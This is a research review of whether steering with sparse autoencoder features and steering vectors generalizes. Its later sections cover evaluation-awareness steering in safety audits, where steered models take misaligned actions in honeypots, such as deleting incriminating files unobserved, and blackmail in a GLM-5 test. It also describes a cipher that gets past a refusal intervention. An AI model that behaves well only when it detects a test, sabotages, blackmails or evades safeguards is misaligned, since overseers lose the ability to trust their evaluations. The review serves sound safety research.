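For large edits, one can simply try the intervention once. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, base a selection rule on this idea. They first multiply a feature's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into token scores. This technique, the logit lens, gives the 20 tokens that the direction most directly promotes. A feature has a high input score if those tokens are also the ones on which it is most active. For the output score, they strongly amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and take whichever of the 20 tokens ranks highest:

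output score = increase in (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

Features rarely have both a high input score and a high output score. One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model has an input score of 0.82, because it activates on forms of the word "primary", but its output score is almost zero. When Arad and colleagues steered with it at high strength, the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose "hair" was a mess. In random samples of features from every layer, input scores were high in early layers, output scores were high in late layers, and both were low in the middle.

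The researchers then steered on 50 sentence openings and counted how many of a feature's 20 tokens appeared in each continuation. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores above 0.9. Random subsets of the same size did no better than the full set. Layer depth doesn't explain the whole difference, because filtering by output score also raised the average among late-layer features alone.

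An intervention on one prompt helped predict the results on 50 others, which is a modest success in predicting effects in new contexts. However, they were all short sentence openings, and the score and the test count the same tokens. A high output score is therefore good evidence that a feature will make the model write certain words, but predicting whether it will make the model more honest or more willing to refuse requires a different measure.

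Arad and colleagues report that filtering features makes SAE steering two to three times as effective on AxBench, a steering benchmark, as in the results published by the benchmark's creators. The improvement over their own unfiltered features was smaller, with the score rising from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 in a later one. Filtering is worthwhile, but it doesn't help with concepts that have only low-scoring features.

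Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, predict a feature's effects from the weights, without running any text. They select features whose ten most promoted tokens resemble one another in spelling and meaning, such as "trust", "distrust" and "trusted", and whose influence falls on few tokens. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models meet their thresholds. To check the predictions, they ablated such features in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each on the prompt where it was most active. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, this changed the top token's score more than ablating a comparison feature of the same size.

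So the decoder direction can help predict the effect of an intervention when activity does not, at least for a minority of features. But Liu and Deng measured the size of the change in the token's score, not whether the score rose or fell, and a feature's label is most likely to fit on the prompt that activates the feature most.

A feature's activity gives some information about the effect of intervening on it. Hoang and colleagues looked for features that were active just before the answer on at least 90% of the prompts in a task. In one task, the model must find a trigger word among distractors and give the label that goes with it. Ablating nine such features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, while ablating nine others with similar activity left it at 94% on average.

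Researchers still can't tell from a feature's activity which way intervening on it will push the output. Hoang and colleagues had enough data to examine the effects of 10,632 features tied to facts about cities, and only 25 of them pushed the output in a consistent direction. Someone who wants to disable an ability may be able to use activity to find the features, but steering towards a particular answer also requires knowing the direction of their effects.

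### Convincing labels for untrained networks

Researchers often support a feature's label with an automated score. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes a common version, in which a language model writes a label from example texts and then uses it to predict which new texts will activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions. It is a fair test of whether the label applies to new texts, but it measures only how well the label predicts the feature's activity, not the effects of intervening on it.

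In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues show that such scores can imply little. They trained SAEs on open models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Another language model then labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels on a related measure of how well they predict activity. In many settings, the labels for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones. The difference was clearer in the smallest models than in the larger ones.

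A random network can score well because its activations still carry information about the input token. An SAE can learn features that track this information, and a label such as "the word 'your'" then predicts such a feature's activity well. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks were mostly active on one or a few distinct tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests that they are more abstract, but the scores did not reflect this.

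The experiment shows that a label can score highly on its test even in a network that has learned nothing. Such a network produces gibberish with or without steering, so strengthening its "your" feature could not make it address the reader. A high score is therefore not enough to show that a feature will have the effect its label suggests. The experiment does not show that the features of trained models are artefacts.

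Intervention tests need a similar control. Hoang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues that used a trained language model but kept the SAE's encoder or decoder weights at random values. Editing what the model recalled worked about as well with these SAEs as with fully trained ones. If random directions can pass an editing test, passing it is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

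### The model's own route or another one

A feature or steering vector can also have the intended effect without working the way its label suggests. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) ask, in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, whether steering puts the model into a state it normally uses for a task or produces the same answer in some other way.

Shih and colleagues begin with an edit that changes the model's working state. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a list of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state is a bit that depends on the order of the moves. They flipped the model's internal record of this bit at the token where the model had written it, and left the text unchanged. The model then applied the next move to the altered state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another. Comparable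 edits in random directions had this effect in about 2% of cases.

Varying the next move tests whether the model computes with the edited bit. Suppose the bit is 0 and the researcher edits it to 1. The model should then write 1 if the next move leaves the bit alone and 0 if the move flips it. An edit that only pushed the model towards writing 1 would succeed in the first case but fail in the second. In the experiment, changing the move changed the answer as expected, so the model was computing with the edited bit.

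Shih and colleagues then steered the same model with a function vector for this task. The vector produced the intended next state on 64% of new examples, compared with 80% for the direct edit. The two interventions would look similar if judged by the model's answers alone, but only 6% to 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the subspace where the team had found the bit.

The main test used two ordinary language tasks, one in a Qwen model and one in a Llama model. Each prompt had ten worked examples, either paired correctly or with the answers shuffled so that they no longer showed the task. The researchers intervened on the shuffled prompts, at the last token. As a reference, they replaced that token's activation with the one from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer. This is bound to work, because the last layer's activation at that token determines the next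 word. They compared other interventions, each at the chosen layer only, by their share of the reference effect:

| Intervention at one layer | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Insert the activation from the correct prompt | 1% | −2% |
| Add the function vector, scaled to the natural difference between the prompts | 1% | 2% |
| Add the function vector at its working strength | 54% | 82% |
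| Add one of four other directions, equally long | 18% to 67% | −32% to 8% |

At the strength where it worked, the function vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Inserting the model's own activation or a vector of natural size at that layer did almost nothing. So in these two cases, steering did not work by recreating the activation that the model normally has at that point. In Qwen, a function vector for a different task worked slightly better than the task's own. A researcher who tried only the task's own vector would have had no reason to doubt that it represented the past tense.

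Inserting an activation at a single layer is a demanding test, though. The later layers can still read the shuffled examples from earlier tokens, which may undo the change. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the natural state for the task may also be spread over several tokens or layers. They chose only one task and layer per model, where steering was known to work well. To look for signs that later layers convert the large change into a state that sustains itself, they subtracted the vector a few layers later. Its task-specific effect disappeared, so they found no evidence of a quick conversion.

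How steering works affects whether the model's ordinary behaviour can be used to predict transfer. If steering recreates a state that the model normally uses, later layers should treat it as they do when it arises naturally. Observing the model translate correctly in emails, dialogue and code comments would then be a reason to expect steering to work there too. If steering works through an unusually large change to the activations, those observations are of little help, because the result depends on how later layers respond to activations they do not normally receive, and that response could differ between contexts.

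In another experiment, Shih and colleagues kept the task the same but changed which output labels stood for which answers. Without steering, the models adapted to the new labels, but the steering vector's effect did not reverse to match. Part of the effect remained tied to the original words, so applying the vector with the new labels would have pushed the model towards wrong answers.

An intervention that works by an unnatural route can still transfer to new contexts. In Nadaf's experiments, most function vectors kept nearly all of their effect on reworded prompts. A push towards Spanish words can work in many contexts, as long as the user wants Spanish words in all of them. But the user has less reason to expect the intervention to work in contexts that nobody has tried.

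Shih and colleagues tested function vectors, not SAE features, but the same doubt applies to any feature that steers the model only at values far above its natural range. The need for such large values also limits the use of gradients, which predict the effects of small edits well. Neither function vector had much effect at the natural scale, so the edits that are easiest to predict may often be too small to be useful.

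## Does losing to simple baselines count against SAE features?

On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark of steering methods, telling a model to mention a concept, such as bridges, or fine-tuning it on text about that concept worked far better than steering with SAE features. Google DeepMind's interpretability team cited that result among its reasons for scaling back its SAE research. But a low score on AxBench does not necessarily mean that a feature's effect fails to generalize. The feature's label may be wrong, the steering strength may be unsuitable, or the direction may not produce the concept in any context.

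### How AxBench scores steering

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared twelve ways of controlling the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They used public SAEs for two layers of each model and feature labels from Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features. Language models, mostly GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, had written the labels. For each layer, Wu and colleagues sampled 500 labels and treated each one as a concept. This matched concepts to features automatically, because they judged the SAE on the feature that carried the label.

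The other methods needed examples or instructions. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the model to be steered wrote 72 ordinary responses. Steering vectors came from the difference between the two groups, while fine-tuning used only the responses with the concept. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept even where it seemed out of place, and the researchers put this instruction before the user's request.

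They tested each concept on ten requests from AlpacaEval, a public set of instructions for chat models. For the steering methods, they tried 14 strengths, chose the best one on five of the requests and reported the score on the other five. GPT-4o mini rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it related to the request, and whether it was fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

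score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, and a single zero makes the whole score zero. Jørgensen and Hansen give real examples of both. When an "alcohol" feature was strengthened, the model correctly translated "good evening" as "Bonsoir" and then warned against excessive drinking, which earned 1.5. When a "China" feature was strengthened, the model answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That answer got 2 for the concept and 1 for fluency but 0 for the request, so it scored zero. A feature can therefore have a strong effect that fits its label and still score poorly on AxBench.

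The score also depends on whether the ratings are averaged over the requests before or after they are combined. Suppose one answer gets 2 for the concept, 0 for the request and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. Wu and colleagues would score each answer zero, for an average of zero. Arad and colleagues, whose filtered features seemed to approach fine-tuning, averaged each rating over the requests first, which would give these two answers averages of 1, 1 and 2 and a combined score of 1.2. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This may partly explain why their unfiltered features scored 0.293 in a layer where Wu and colleagues had measured 0.191, and it makes comparisons between the two sets of scores unreliable.

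### The results

The table shows scores averaged over both models and both layers. The last column is the share of concepts on which each method beat the SAE feature, with ties counted as half.

| Method | What it does | Score | Beat the SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds an instruction before the request | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT | Fine-tunes a small edit to the activations | 0.741 | 89.0% |
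| LoRA | Fine-tunes a small addition to the weights | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | Adds one direction, trained on the examples | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference of means | Adds an ordinary steering vector | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE feature | Adds the decoder direction | 0.165 | – |
| Linear probe | Adds the direction that best detects the concept | 0.098 | 43.0% |

Full fine-tuning scored 0.676, but Wu and colleagues had the resources to run it for only 20 concepts on the smaller model. The SAE score fell to 0.088 when they clamped features instead of adding the features' directions.

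SAE features matched or beat prompting on at most 11% of the concepts. Their average score of 0.165 is about what you would get if one feature in nine scored 1.5 and the others scored zero, so it doesn't mean that every feature worked a little.

Losing to prompting is weak evidence about whether the features are real. As Jørgensen and Hansen point out, developers train chat models to follow instructions but not to respond to edited activations. Asking people to raise an arm also works better than stimulating their motor cortex, but this is no evidence against the motor cortex's role in movement. For someone who only wants the model to mention a concept, though, the comparison is fair, and prompting is the better choice.

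The comparison with ReFT-r1 is more informative about the features, because ReFT-r1 also adds one direction at the same layer. Its score of 0.543 shows that such an edit can often produce the concept, so the low SAE score is not due to a general limit on steering. However, the comparison favours ReFT-r1 when an SAE feature's label is wrong. With a feature like the "Morocco" one that made Llama repeat "morning", ReFT-r1 would learn a direction from examples about Morocco, while the SAE feature would be judged against the wrong label.

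Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the poor SAE scores partly reflect poor labels. They tried to correct for this by using the labelled examples to choose, for each concept, the feature whose activity best distinguished texts with the concept from texts without it. This raised the average AUC-ROC for detecting the concept from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. This result leaves open whether another feature in the dictionary would have had the right effect.

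### New labels from forum tags

Jørgensen and Hansen tried to do SAEs more justice by choosing both features and labels differently. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they checked how well the feature's activity predicted the tag. They counted a feature as active on a post if it was active on more than a certain share of the tokens, using whichever share gave the best match. The measure of the match is a modified F1 score:

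match = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

TP is the number of posts that have the tag and activate the feature, FP the number that activate the feature but lack the tag, and FN the number that have the tag but don't activate the feature. The weight w is 1 in the ordinary F1 score. In their version, it depends on how common the tag is and is about 10 for a tag on 1% of posts.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball". Feature A is active on 60 of them and on 5 other posts, while feature B is active on 90 of them and on 50 others. With the ordinary score, B gets 0.75 and A gets 0.73. With the higher weight, A gets 0.57 and B gets 0.26. The method therefore gives higher scores to features that are seldom active on other topics, even if they miss many posts about their own.

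Jørgensen and Hansen discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with low output scores, which measure how much a feature promotes its own tokens. They kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs for each forum, then steered Gemma 2 9B with each feature on 20 AlpacaEval requests. They chose each feature's steering strength on some of the requests, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with different splits.

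On several forums, the SAE features scored about as high as AxBench's LoRA baseline, roughly 0.6 for this model, but lower than prompting. The gap to prompting mostly closed on the concept rating alone, so most of it came from less fluent or less relevant answers. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful in research than in production.

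They had tuned the settings of their method by hand on layer 32 and seven forums, holding out layer 17 and the forums on chemistry, cooking, computer science and politics. Results varied between forums but were mostly similar, so the labelling method seems to work beyond the material used to develop it. This is evidence that the method generalizes, but it doesn't show that one feature has the same effect in different contexts. The same method also did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with a public set of SAEs for that model.

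Being on par with LoRA is less impressive than it sounds, because the two methods were scored on different concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench, which used Neuronpedia labels, and compared it with SAE scores for their own tags. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on the labels, probably because simple topics are easier to work into an answer, so LoRA might have improved too. LoRA's score also depends heavily on the set-up, so the AxBench figure is not a fixed standard. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for LoRA on Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 0.64 in AxBench, though it used different requests and shorter answers, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

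The studies also selected features differently. Wu and colleagues sampled features and tested whether they worked, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen searched a dictionary of about 131,000 features for the most promising ones. Jørgensen and Hansen's result shows that an SAE contains features that steer well, but those features may not include one that fits the particular concept a user has in mind.

### Telling the causes of a low score apart

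A high score is easier to interpret than a low one. For example, a "dinosaur" feature might be chosen from its activity on forum posts, then used to steer a chat model that is asked to name a YouTube channel about graduate school applications. If the model suggests dinosaur-themed names, the label, steering strength and direction must all have been good enough, and the effect must have generalized to a request unlike the posts. A score of zero shows only that something went wrong, and a researcher has to change one thing at a time to find out what.

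The AxBench paper describes choosing the best steering strength separately for every method and concept, and scaling it by the feature's maximum activation. Individual strengths therefore can't explain Jørgensen and Hansen's improvement. They say that Wu and colleagues used one strength for all features, which would have been a serious handicap because features in the same model can need very different strengths. Jørgensen and Hansen did choose from more closely spaced strengths and tested them on more requests. But when they steered with 100 random features under their Neuronpedia labels, they got scores close to AxBench's. If they searched for strengths in the same way there, the more careful search made little difference.

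Jørgensen and Hansen compared the features their method selected with random features, using Neuronpedia labels for both. The selected features steered better even without the filter on output scores, and adding the filter helped only modestly more. So choosing better features explains part of the improvement. The comparison is slightly confounded, because a feature that closely follows a forum tag may also be easier for a language model to label correctly.

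A larger comparison also suggests that the choice of feature matters. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* applied AxBench's steering score to 90 SAEs for three models. SAEs whose labels better predicted their features' activity also tended to steer better, but the rank correlation was only 0.298. Ignoring ties, the SAE with better labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs. The researchers then selected features by how much strengthening them changed the model's confidence in its next token. Steering scores were on average 52.5% higher than when features were selected by output score, and the correlation with label quality disappeared.

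An SAE's general quality seems to matter less, at least among reasonably good ones. Jørgensen and Hansen got similar results from SAEs with few and many active features. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) compared 13 SAEs for the same layer and found that neither the number of active features nor reconstruction accuracy reliably predicted how well they steered. The paper suggests that it matters more whether an SAE happens to contain a useful direction for the task.

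Once the steering strength is fixed, a feature's label does not affect the intervention. A researcher can therefore isolate the label's effect on the concept rating by having a judge rate the same steered answers twice, once with the old label and once with a new one. Any difference between the ratings must come from the label or from the judge's understanding of it.

Some of the low scores come from the judge. Jørgensen and Hansen steered with a "cavalry" feature on a request to clarify the sentence "The chicken is ready to eat". The model's answer began with a horse that was ready to eat, and the judge gave it zero for the concept. A "Spain" feature produced a code comment in Spanish and also got zero. Both ratings can be defended, but both features clearly did something related to their labels. In a small trial, Danish students rated some outputs higher than GPT-4o mini did, though there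 was no clear evidence that the judge favours particular steering methods.

A test of whether a feature's effect extends to new instructions would keep the feature, label and strength fixed and change only the kind of request. AxBench runs a limited version of this test by choosing the strength on five requests and testing it on five others. All ten come from the same collection, so this covers only new prompts of the same kind. A feature that failed on the second five may also have failed on the first five, in which case there was no effect to generalize.

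The experiments so far compare as follows:

| Comparison | What it mainly varies | Effect on steering |
|---|---|---|
| Feature chosen by label or by activity on examples | Match between activity and concept | Almost none |
| AxBench's strengths or a finer search | Strength | Apparently little |
| Random or selected features, all with Neuronpedia labels | Direction | Selected features are better |
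| Selected features with or without the output filter | Direction | Modest gain from the filter |

None of these comparisons varies the kind of request.

### Why average success is an indirect test

AxBench reports a single average, which can't show how an effect changes between contexts. Suppose an SAE feature scores 0.2 on both ordinary questions and requests for computer code, while a trained vector scores 1.0 on questions and 0.6 on code. The vector loses 40% of its effect on code and the feature loses none, but the vector still scores higher on both kinds of request. A user should therefore prefer the vector, as the ranking suggests, even though the feature's effect is more stable.

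The harmonic mean can also make an effect seem to disappear. If a steered model mentions China equally often in two contexts but stops answering the question in one of them, its score there falls to zero. The concept rating would show that the intended effect carried over, and the request rating would show a side effect, so reporting the three ratings separately is more useful for testing generalization.

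So losing on AxBench counts against picking a feature by its automatic label and expecting it to steer a chat model well. It is weak evidence against the features being real patterns, and almost no evidence about whether the features that do steer well keep their effects in other contexts.

### Detecting harmful requests on a new distribution

In a 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAE features on a new distribution, but for detection rather than intervention. They trained classifiers to recognize harmful intent from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. They had expected a few SAE features to do better on the new distribution than an ordinary linear probe, which can use every number in the activation and so might pick up accidental patterns.

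The training prompts included harmful requests, some wrapped in jailbreaks, and harmless ones. Some of the harmless prompts looked harmful, such as those asking how many words a harmful request contained. For the new distribution, the team took prompts from other datasets and added jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They also added new kinds of harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a harmful request in capital letters.

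The linear probe was almost perfect everywhere, with an AUC-ROC of 0.999 on the new distribution. Single SAE features could not fit even the training prompts. Combinations of about 20 features fit them and also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but performed clearly worse than the linear probe on the new distribution. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

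One reason is that the SAE loses information. Training linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activations lowered their AUC-ROC by 0.0018 on new prompts of the same kind and by 0.048 on the new distribution. The second drop is about 27 times as large, and a test on familiar kinds of prompt would hardly have revealed it. This problem need not affect steering, since addition and clamping both preserve the information the SAE missed.

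Smith and colleagues offer several other explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly, or its features may represent accidental patterns as well as they represent real ones. SAE features helped them find one such accidental pattern in their data. One of the features that best separated the harmful and harmless sets responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data, which probably helped the linear probe too.

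In a discussion of the report, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that even a perfect SAE might not have beaten the baseline. Marks argued that the experiment tests whether classifiers generalize better when they rely on a few concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs, and that a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones the classifier may use. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but that such a large one suggests the SAEs did not find the right concepts. Marks is right that even a perfect SAE might not have had an advantage, but this doesn't explain why the features did so much worse. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reported a similar result. SAE-based classifiers sometimes won on single datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary classifiers did not consistently improve performance.

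None of this measures what happens when someone steers with the features. The method that detects harmful intent best may not provide the best direction for steering. In AxBench, linear probes detected concepts far better than SAE features did (AUC-ROC of 0.940 against 0.695), but their directions scored lower for steering (0.098 against 0.165). To learn which direction keeps its effect under unfamiliar jailbreaks, researchers would have to steer with both on those prompts.

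## What safety uses require of an intervention

Steering a chatbot towards a cheerful tone can fail on one reply in fifty with little harm, but a single failure could be a disaster when the steering is meant to stop a model from helping to build weapons. The requests that matter most for safety are also the least likely to be in the discovery context. They are rare, they may involve situations that did not exist when researchers built the intervention, and attackers deliberately word them in unusual ways to get past safeguards.

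### What a clean test record can show

Suppose researchers test a refusal intervention on 300 independent prompts and it works every time. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.01

The researchers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. But a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million tests without a failure.

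The tests also have to be independent. If the 300 prompts are ten variations on each of 30 templates, and the intervention always works on either all ten variations of a template or none, the researchers have in effect run only 30 tests. The bound then rises to almost 10%.

A bound on the failure rate applies only to the distribution of prompts that was tested. Suppose the intervention fails on every request written in a certain cipher and on no others, and one in 1,000 prompts in the test distribution uses that cipher. The chance that 300 tests include no such prompt is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. The true failure rate on this distribution is 0.1%, well within the 1% bound. But an attacker who discovers the cipher can use it for every request, and the intervention will then fail every time.

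### Side effects at safe strengths

An intervention can also have its intended effect and still cause harm by changing something else. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), an early attempt to measure such changes, steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 SAE features related to social bias and politics, at strengths from −20 to 20. Steering with any of these features between −5 and 5 had little effect on the model's accuracy on general and medical knowledge, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range.

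Some features did roughly what their labels suggest. Strengthening a feature for multiple perspectives and balance reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%. But raising a "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased gender bias by 10%. It also increased age bias by 13%, although the feature isn't necessarily active on text about age. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigration changed them by only 3.9%.

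A steering strength that preserves general ability can therefore still change behaviour that nobody meant to change. With 29 features and 11 measures of bias, the study covered 319 combinations, so some of the unexpected effects may be due to chance. Preliminary experiments with prompting produced comparable side effects, so the problem may not be specific to feature steering. Anthropic concluded that developers would need to evaluate a model steered this way carefully before deploying it.

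Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) later reported, in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, that steering for traits not explicitly tied to refusal can weaken or strengthen a model's resistance to jailbreaks. The method in *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) removes much of the loss of safety caused by steering while largely keeping the intended effect.

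A broader side effect is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) found that steering can do the same. The steering vectors came from the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's. A vector from one narrow task led to harmful answers in all 16 categories of request tested.

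In this case the effect spread too far beyond its intended domain. Its severity depended on the steering strength, the layer and the model, and Cao and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the effects of steering mostly stayed within one domain. Cao and colleagues also took their vectors from models trained on bad examples, so the result doesn't establish that a vector for politeness, for example, would behave the same way. Still, it shows that testing an intervention only in its intended domain could miss serious harm elsewhere.

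### Choosing a fair control

If steering can have such broad effects, perhaps any large enough steering vector would change the behaviour. Researchers usually check this by steering with random vectors of the same length. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) shows that the result of this check depends on how they choose the random vectors.

They built an ordinary steering vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, measured its effect on 128 questions, and compared it with 960 other directions. Directions of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, so they adjusted the strength of each one until the average change in next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts was about the same.

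| Comparison directions | How the researchers made them | Number with a larger average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fully random | Any direction in activation space | 0 of 320 |
| Random within a subspace | Mixtures of the eight directions along which activations vary most | 0 of 320 |
| Sign-randomized | The differences behind the steering vector, each reversed or not at random, then averaged | 4 of 320 |

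Four sign-randomized directions beat the steering vector, slightly too many to meet the 1% significance threshold that the researchers had set in advance. But sign-randomized directions can be very similar to the original vector. For example, the differences (5, 0), (5, 0), (3, 4) and (3, −4) have an average of (4, 0). Reversing only the third changes the average to (2.5, −2), which still has a cosine of 0.78 with the original. In the experiment, the four directions that beat the steering vector all had cosines above 0.8 with it, so they do not show that an unrelated direction works as well. Fully random directions, by contrast, are almost at right angles to the vector, so beating them is a fairly weak test.

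The worst cases matter more for safety than the average, so Luo and colleagues also looked at the seventh-lowest effect among the 128 questions, which marks roughly the worst 5%. It was negative, meaning that steering moved the answer the wrong way, and it was not detectably better than the same measure for any of the three kinds of comparison direction. They don't know how sensitive this test is, but it can be passed: a vector for continuing English text in French passed both this test and the test of the average effect in two models.

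The effect on sycophancy also transferred poorly to independent data. The change in answer scores transferred only in Qwen, and the change in accuracy did not transfer in any model tested.

### Suppressing awareness of being tested

The choice of control matters because developers already use steering in safety audits, such as the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Nanda and colleagues use as their main example. The 8% misalignment rate in that example comes from Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*.

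Anthropic's researchers tried 14 directions, subtracting one at a time at every token. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Four of these had become more active on misalignment tests during training. The researchers found the other six by less systematic methods, such as looking at which features were active when the model said it was being tested. The remaining four were steering vectors, each from one pair of short prompts. One pair contrasted "The following is a fictional scenario" with "The following is a real scenario".

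The experiments used several sets of scenarios, including honeypots, in which the model could misbehave without being caught, for example by deleting incriminating files while logging is off.

| Scenarios | Unsteered model mentions a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
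| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

As a control, the researchers subtracted ten random SAE features, scaled to the same length, on the honeypots. These reduced talk of being tested by a smaller amount and produced no misaligned actions. This is good evidence that the largest effects did not come only from disturbing the model's activations. It is weaker evidence for directions that produced only one or two misaligned actions, because zero in 100 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

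Anthropic calls the effect on misalignment "highly dataset-dependent" and takes this as a sign that the model is fairly well aligned, not merely good at spotting tests. That is plausible, but the steering may also have removed the model's awareness of being tested less effectively in some scenarios than in others. Steering with a feature can also exaggerate the feature's ordinary role. In 1,000 honeypot responses from an earlier version of the model, the natural activity of four of the features only weakly predicted which responses were misaligned.

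In 2026, Anthropic changed the method. It used only steering vectors, applied them at all layers, and made its controls from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". A strength of 1 means the vector is about as long as an average activation in the model's middle layer. Anthropic reported the results for Claude Opus 4.6 in February and for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in April. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 followed in June.

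| Model | Strength | Effect of awareness vectors on misaligned behaviour | Effect of controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.1 | Moderate increase from one of four | Much smaller |
| Mythos Preview | 0.1 | Moderate increase from all three | Smaller |
| Mythos 5 | 0.01 | Clear increase from one of three | Comparable to that one or smaller |

The only effective vector in Opus 4.6 came from contrasting a test with a conversation. In Mythos 5, a vector from the same contrast had no more effect than the controls. The contrast may not have carried over to the new model, or the vector may have been too weak at a tenth of the strength used in Opus 4.6. A dose-response curve for each model could show which. The vector may also make a model more friendly and conversational, which Anthropic acknowledges as a possible confounder.

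Control vectors had large effects in another model too. A team at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment on GLM-5, a model with public weights, using a scenario that tempts it to blackmail someone. Gala Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary, reports that a vector about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector for awareness of being tested. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf made the model say it was being tested, and it didn't blackmail anyone. The team still thought Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real gaming of tests, but advised caution about safety claims based on them.

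Whether an intervention improves or worsens a model's behavior can also depend on the scenario. In *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, steering a model with a vector for being graded by a machine instead of a person made it behave worse in scenarios about murder and corporate espionage, but slightly better in one about blackmail.

These results make it risky to treat a steered model's misalignment rate as an estimate of how it behaves in real use. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the pragmatic approach, calls the 8% rate for Sonnet 4.5 "more realistic" than the original 0%, but this assumes steering changed only the model's awareness of the test.

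### Whether an imperfect tool is worth using

One option is to require proof that interventions on features generalize before anyone relies on them, because an auditor who trusts a faulty tool may approve a model that needed more scrutiny. A review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, illustrates this concern. In *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low. But it found several of the supporting claims weak, suspected there might be undetected problems, and recommended a deeper investigation of the model's awareness of being tested.

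Anthropic, by contrast, recommends in its system card for Sonnet 4.5 that audits of model internals become a standard part of testing before release, while acknowledging that developers also need more realistic tests. On this view, an imperfect tool is worth using if it can reveal problems that other tests miss.

If a steered model misbehaves, investigators can look for the same behaviour without steering, so a false alarm only wastes their time. A faulty intervention can do real harm when the steered model behaves well, because they may wrongly conclude that it is safe. In Opus 4.6, blackmail stayed near zero under steering, and the model almost stopped mentioning the test. But when Anthropic used a second model to interpret the activations, it still often found signs that the model knew it was being tested. The low blackmail rate therefore doesn't show how a model unaware of the test would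 behave.

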